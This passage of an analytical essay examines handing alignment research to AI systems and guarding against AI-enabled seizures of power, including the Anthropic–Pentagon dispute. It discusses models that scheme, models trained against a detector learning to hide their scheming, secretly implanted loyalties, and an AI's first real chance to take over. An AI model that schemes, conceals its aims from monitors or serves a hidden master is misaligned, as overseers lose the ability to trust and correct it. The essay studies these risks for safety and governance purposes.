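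Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, because every safety assessment depends on some conceptual judgement. Developers can't give a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results prove. AI could make such judgements badly without intending to deceive. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

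Copies of one model may also share blind spots. In the April study, agents that didn't receive different starting points soon settled on similar ideas. This can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten AI-written papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33% even if every paper were free of errors.

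AI companies have commercial reasons to solve part of this problem, since they also want AI to design products and plan experiments that are hard to evaluate. But they may solve it late in the takeoff, and they can tolerate more mistakes in commercial work than in safety work. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get another try if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe.

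Methods for judging research done by AI have so far lagged behind AI's ability to produce it. Researchers have proposed scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone, for example by breaking a question into smaller ones or by having two AIs argue opposite sides. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier company using such a method in production, and no literature on how people could review the volume of work that automated researchers would produce.

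### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more basic objection that would apply even if developers could judge every experiment correctly. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, they divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone. Before that point, researchers can survive a failed test and learn from it. Alignment methods must then work the first time they are used past that point, on systems unlike any that researchers could safely test.

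They compare this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town, but he would know that people were watching and could remove him, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Researchers could similarly trick an AI into believing it had a chance to take over. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that finds a real opportunity, so the researchers would need a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable. They couldn't test that theory safely either, and a theory that has passed many tests can still fail under new conditions. Newton's laws, for example, passed every practical test for two centuries but would have misdirected a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

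Clymer replies that AI can cross the gap in small steps. Suppose developers have an AI that reliably does the work a leading researcher does in three months. That AI helps them build and check one that can do six months' work, which helps with one that can do a year's, and so on. After eight doublings, the AI can do 64 years' work. No system has to judge a successor very different from itself, and each can learn from what went wrong with the previous one.

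Small errors could still add up. If each of the eight steps had a 5% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed flaw, the chance of at least one would be about 34%. At 1% per step, it would be about 8%. Clymer hopes that trustworthy systems would stop errors from accumulating by finding and repairing flaws in one another. This works only if the early systems are trustworthy, and Clymer regards ensuring that as the main problem left for people.

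Critics in the same discussion asked what developers should do when they catch an early system scheming. If developers train the system until their detector no longer detects anything, they may have only taught it to hide its scheming. Clymer suggests keeping a second detector out of training and using it to check whether the scheming has stopped. One critic answered that developers still mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or just lost the warning sign.

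Small steps are a good answer to the worry that researchers will learn nothing useful beforehand. They answer Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because one of the steps, however small, will be the first to give an AI a real opportunity to take over. Developers can prepare for that step by predicting in writing how each new model will behave and then checking. A theory that has predicted eight steps correctly deserves more trust on the ninth than an untested one, but it could still fail under new conditions, as Newton's laws do at speeds close to that of light.

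The steps help most when there is time between them. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, so a six-week safety study would be three doublings out of date when it ended. Chan and colleagues also note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

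### What has to come first

Clymer's essay implies that a developer should first concentrate on making the first AI researchers competent and free of hidden goals, then leave methods for aligning vastly superhuman systems to those AIs. That defers most of the alignment problem, but several things have to be ready when the developer begins handing over the research.

Before takeoff, researchers should develop ways to judge AI-produced research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that people needn't hurry to automate alignment experiments, because companies will automate capabilities research anyway and it requires nearly the same skills. He considers it more valuable to work out what the experiments should measure, since even thousands of automated researchers can't improve a score that nobody has defined. He also warns that a poor measure can do harm,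 because agents that maximize it might produce a worse model than developers would get by following their best guess about how to train one.

Researchers can start testing ways of judging research now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI system research projects that people have finished but whose results the system hasn't seen. In another experiment, non-experts would evaluate work with AI help, and their verdicts would be compared with those of experts. A third would have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, also with AI help, try to find them. If reviewers miss half the planted errors, developers learn that the review method is unreliable while such errors are still harmless.

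Experience with earlier models also takes time to accumulate, because a record of predictions across five generations of models can't be completed until all five exist. Today's models are unusually good to learn from because they often reveal a bad intention in their written reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways, so researchers can usually tell whether a method for catching them has worked. Researchers may have fewer chances to check this with future models. The records are easy to keep, and automated researchers produce good ones because they log the failed attempts that people seldom publish.

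Trained people are scarce. By Transformer's figures, about 600 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, up sixfold since OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. If a company ran a million automated researchers, and a person needed only one hour to review every 100 hours of their work, reviewing it all would take 10,000 people. Better tools could greatly reduce that number, but someone would still have to recognise when the tools were wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that people may lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they do less of the research themselves. Experts are also needed earlier, to produce examples and feedback for training the AI. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with little of either.

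Companies should agree on standards of evidence before they have a model to approve. They would need to settle how low the estimated chance of scheming must be, who has to accept the estimate, and which discoveries would stop the handover. A company that waits until it has finished a model that could put it months ahead will be tempted to choose a standard the model can meet. The details can change as evidence comes in, but anyone who wants to weaken the standards should have to explain why to people outside the project.

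Developers also need compute for all this, and they need to commit to providing it before takeoff. A company can move chips from capabilities to safety in a day, but it is less likely to want to in the middle of a race, which is one reason the AI Futures Project proposes safety quotas. The research itself looks inexpensive. At $22 an hour, 100 years of full-time work, or about 200,000 hours, would cost roughly $4.4 million. This estimate assumes an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of an expert's, which the rejected papers give reason to doubt, and that every experiment is as small as those in the April study.

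### What gains by waiting

Experiments on the models that companies will use have to wait until those models exist. Methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, as the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests. Wen and colleagues also found that several approaches failed mainly because their small models weren't capable enough, so these approaches might succeed on better ones. A well-designed set of tests stays useful longer than a technique for today's models, because researchers can adapt the tests and rerun them on each new model, replacing any that have become too easy.

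Repairing a known failure is also a good task to leave until late. If a new model flatters its users and researchers have several reliable tests for flattery, automated researchers can probably reduce the problem within days. They can't do this for a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to predict the next model's new failures, using what researchers knew about each earlier generation before its failures appeared. This method also depends on records that people keep now.

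Some late experiments will be slow. In the August study, each agent had 48 hours, enough for at most 96 half-hour training runs. A more dangerous failure might appear only after a model has worked on its own for three days, so 48 hours would be too short for even one trial. Running many trials at once helps only partly, since researchers need the results of one round to design the next. Capabilities research often gets results faster, so alignment could fall behind even if AI speeds up both. Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves time for four three-day rounds, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would allow 20 to 30.

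## Legal and political checks on power

Even if alignment research succeeds, most people could be left with no say over their future, because some of those an aligned AI serves may want to use it to seize power. Courts, voters, rival companies and rival states can each resist such an attempt, which normally makes it difficult.

Legal and political checks need to be strengthened before people learn who will gain the most power from AI. After that, those who expect to gain power may no longer want these checks, and they may be strong enough to block them. Strengthening the checks requires no new factories or chips, and a parliament can pass a short law within days if its members want to.

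### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the veil of ignorance, the idea from philosophy that people who don't yet know what position they will hold have a reason to choose rules they could accept if they lost. The United States and China, for example, could agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. They would need to agree before either one wins, because the winner would have no reason to share.

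Whether a country prefers the guarantee depends on how much it values each additional share. A risk-neutral country values 40% exactly twice as much as 20%. For such a country, the guarantee is worth 0.20 and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1, which is also 0.20, so it is indifferent. A risk-averse country cares more about getting the first 20% than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, the comparison becomes

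guarantee: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

gamble: 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.20

The guarantee is now worth more than twice as much. This country would even prefer a guaranteed 5% to the gamble, because √0.05 is about 0.22.

The square root assumes only mild risk aversion about money. US government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, assume considerably more. But leaders may not value power the way households value income. A leader who mainly wants to dominate a rival may care most about the last 20%, and so prefer to gamble.

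Even a risk-neutral country might also prefer to cooperate, because cooperation could make the total so much larger that a smaller fraction of it would be worth more than the country could expect to get by racing. If a race has a 10% chance of ruining both sides and an agreement would avoid that, the gamble is worth only 0.18, while the guarantee is still worth 0.20.

The same arithmetic shows how the opportunity for agreement disappears. Suppose two rivals each value a share at its square root, and one of them will take everything if they don't agree. A side with probability p of winning will then accept any guaranteed share larger than p².

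| Favourite's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Most it would leave its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | Nothing |

The weaker side can therefore lose most of its potential gains well before anyone wins. Overconfidence can also prevent an agreement. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64%, and no division satisfies both.

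MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about politics within one country. Almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain enormous power from AI, those people will work harder to keep it, and by then it may be too late to restrict them.

### How a small group could seize power

According to Chan and colleagues, existing checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everybody else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could give a small group such an advantage.

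AI could weaken checks on power by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems fly the drones and run the ministries, and obey whoever is in command, a ruler can manage without most of those people.

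Another risk is hidden loyalty. Somebody with access to a model's training could make it secretly serve them while it behaved normally for everyone else. If many agencies used that model, this would be like recruiting an agent in each one. The model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors.

The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might use the best models to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons while everybody else had only weaker ones. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret access could use AI to persuade key decision-makers. The danger is smaller if new capabilities spread quickly, because rivals can then use them to respond. During an intelligence explosion, though, even a few months' lead could be a very large advantage.

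| What helps the group | Safeguard | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people can refuse orders | AI that follows the law | A legal duty on suppliers, and tests that use unlawful orders |
| Fewer people can refuse orders | Limits on automated forces | A statute, and separate chains of command |
| Hidden loyalties | Published model specifications, with audits | Complete training records, and auditors who may read them |
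| Exclusive access | Access for every branch of government | Contracts, security clearances and trained staff |

### What each safeguard involves

Law-following AI would refuse to help officials break the law, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Unclear cases are harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who then orders something that might be unconstitutional. The government can hardly function if the AI refuses whenever it has a slight doubt, but if it refuses only when it is certain, a good lawyer could persuade it to do almost anything. Developers can keep adjusting how sure the AI must be before it refuses, but officials must first have accepted that it may refuse at all.

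Obeying the law also isn't enough, because a party that controls the legislature and the courts could change the law and take complete power legally. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that AI might refuse to help with intensely power-seeking actions even when they are legal. This would solve the problem, but it would also give whoever writes the AI's instructions a great deal of political influence.

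A published model specification lets outsiders compare an AI's behaviour with what its developer intended. It can't reveal a hidden loyalty, because nobody would write one into a public document. To find one, auditors would have to examine the training data, the record of who changed the model, and the model's behaviour in staged situations where whoever it secretly serves might benefit. Preserving the training records is more urgent than perfecting the specification, because a developer can revise a specification in a day but nobody can reliably reconstruct the records later.

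To counter exclusive access to AI, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between their branches, and give citizens timely access to AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful acts. A legislature without comparable AI will quickly fall behind an AI-assisted agency it is investigating. Every additional user is another possible route for misuse, but courts and legislators could use a model through a supervised service without holding its weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, which would make it harder for one government to control everything.

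Limits on automated forces are the most urgent of these safeguards in the United States because those forces are growing so fast. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the Pentagon wants to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group about 240-fold in a single year, from $225 million to $55 billion. The Pentagon's current policy on autonomous weapons is a directive, which it can rewrite itself. In May 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies would change more often.

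Congress has moved more slowly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons. The Senate failed to open debate on its annual defence bill on 14 July, and the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to add robust limits to the bill.

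Most debate about autonomous weapons concerns mistakes in war, such as killing civilians. Preventing their use in a coup calls for somewhat different rules. A law could limit how many armed machines one person may command, and require officers in separate chains of command to approve any domestic use. Writing these rules into the command software is easier before the military buys the machines than after thousands are in service.

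### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can try to set limits in its contracts where the law sets none. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tested how well this works.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms when it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

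That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

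Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. A formal order in March gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in that case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before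 he declared it a danger, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law in this case is broader and covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives don't matter. They accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the free speech claim. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed, according to extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

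The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now label as a risk any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. For example, according to the National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might also qualify.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major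 cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon's case is stronger in principle than its conduct suggests. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic can reply that it never objected to a particular operation, stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. That reply would justify ending the contract, but it is much harder to see why the Pentagon also needed to stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work.

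The contract determined which company would supply the Pentagon but did very little to limit what the Pentagon could do. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If Congress had banned the two uses, "all lawful uses" would have excluded them, whichever company's model the Pentagon bought. The punishment may also discourage other companies from asking for limits, since Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business.

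The September ruling also complicates law-following AI. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, training it to refuse unlawful orders might be labeled manipulation too whenever officials disagreed about what was lawful. A statute that required such refusals would protect the developer much better than its own terms of service.

Better auditing could also reduce a problem that both sides had. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, then dropped the claim. It said instead that the company might secretly build limits into future versions that tests would miss, according to Anthropic's court filing in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Detecting such limits is the same technical problem as detecting a hidden loyalty, so an auditor able to find a secret instruction to serve one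 person could probably also find an instruction to fail.

### Would the winner keep its promise?

Critics of an early agreement can say that a country or company with superintelligence could break any promise, and nobody could punish it. The contract with the Pentagon lasted only until one side wanted different terms, and the Pentagon had far less power than a sole owner of superintelligence would.

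A promise can still be worth having if it is unreliable. Suppose one rival has a 20% chance of winning and the other 80%, and they agree to divide everything in those proportions. Let q be the chance that the favourite would keep its word. If the weaker side would keep its own, the agreement is better for it than the race when

√0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8q) > 0.2

This holds if q is above about 31%. The favourite needs more confidence, about 47%, because it has more to lose by keeping its own promise. A risk-neutral country, by contrast, would need complete certainty just to be indifferent. The calculation also assumes that neither country gives up anything in advance. A country that slowed its own research in return for the promise could end up worse off than if it had never agreed.

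Supporters of early agreements reply that some commitments don't depend on the winner's goodwill, because people can build them into institutions, hardware or AI systems. Each of these methods has a weakness.

Institutions bind leaders because many people act on the rules. A court order stops a president only if officials and police follow it. An institution designed now therefore has to ensure that people or independent AI systems can still refuse a leader's orders once most government work is automated. Otherwise its rules may remain in force with nobody able to apply them.

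Hardware can give the losing side something the winner still needs. The rivals might put the most powerful chips in data centres that they guard together, or install switches for disabling each other's chips, which Scher and colleagues mention. The winner could eventually build its own chips in secret, but that would give the other side time to respond. The protection would last longest if the winner couldn't quickly automate factory construction.

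A commitment trained into the AI itself could last longer. Both countries could help train the superintelligence to honour the agreement, check the training and jointly guard the weights. The winner would then depend on a system that refused to help it break the agreement. This would require alignment methods that nobody has yet and verification technology that two hostile governments would both accept. The arrangement would also fail if one side could copy the weights and retrain the model alone.

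MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to produce better ways of making and enforcing commitments. These may arrive too late, when one side is already so far ahead that it no longer wants to commit. Governments could still agree early on the principle and each side's share, put the most important chips under joint control, and design a treaty-keeping AI once that becomes possible. The plan would be seriously incomplete until that AI existed, but it would give the weaker side more than a promise.

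### Rules that protect the people who wrote them

An early agreement would also divide the future according to who is powerful now. A bargain between the United States and China might satisfy both and leave the rest of the world with nothing. Most other countries have no chance of winning, so they aren't behind a veil of ignorance about who will win. Some have bargaining power as long as the leaders need their chips, equipment or electricity, so they too would do better to negotiate early.

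Within a country, sitting politicians would write the rules, and they might give the best AI to existing offices and none to their election challengers. MacAskill and Moorhouse want responsible and accountable people to be in charge when superintelligence arrives, but every incumbent can claim to be responsible and accountable. Chan and colleagues recommend access for civil society, which would help if it included opposition parties and journalists the government dislikes.

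Law-following AI could entrench bad laws as well as good ones. An AI that never helped anyone break the law would have refused to help people hide escaped slaves in the United States. This is a reason to place the strictest duty to follow the law on AI that governments use, because an official who wants to override the law already has the power of the state, which private citizens usually lack.

Expiry dates, a common safeguard against bad rules, suit laws that grant power better than laws that limit it. If an emergency power over AI companies lapses after a year, officials have to persuade the legislature to renew it. But a ban on one person commanding the whole drone fleet could lapse just when somebody has become strong enough to prevent its renewal. Legislators could let emergency powers expire but keep the limits in force unless large majorities vote to repeal them both before and after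 an election. Because this would also make a mistaken limit hard to remove, it should apply only to a few rules about how people gain and lose power. Later voters could still change taxes, welfare and most other policies by an ordinary vote.
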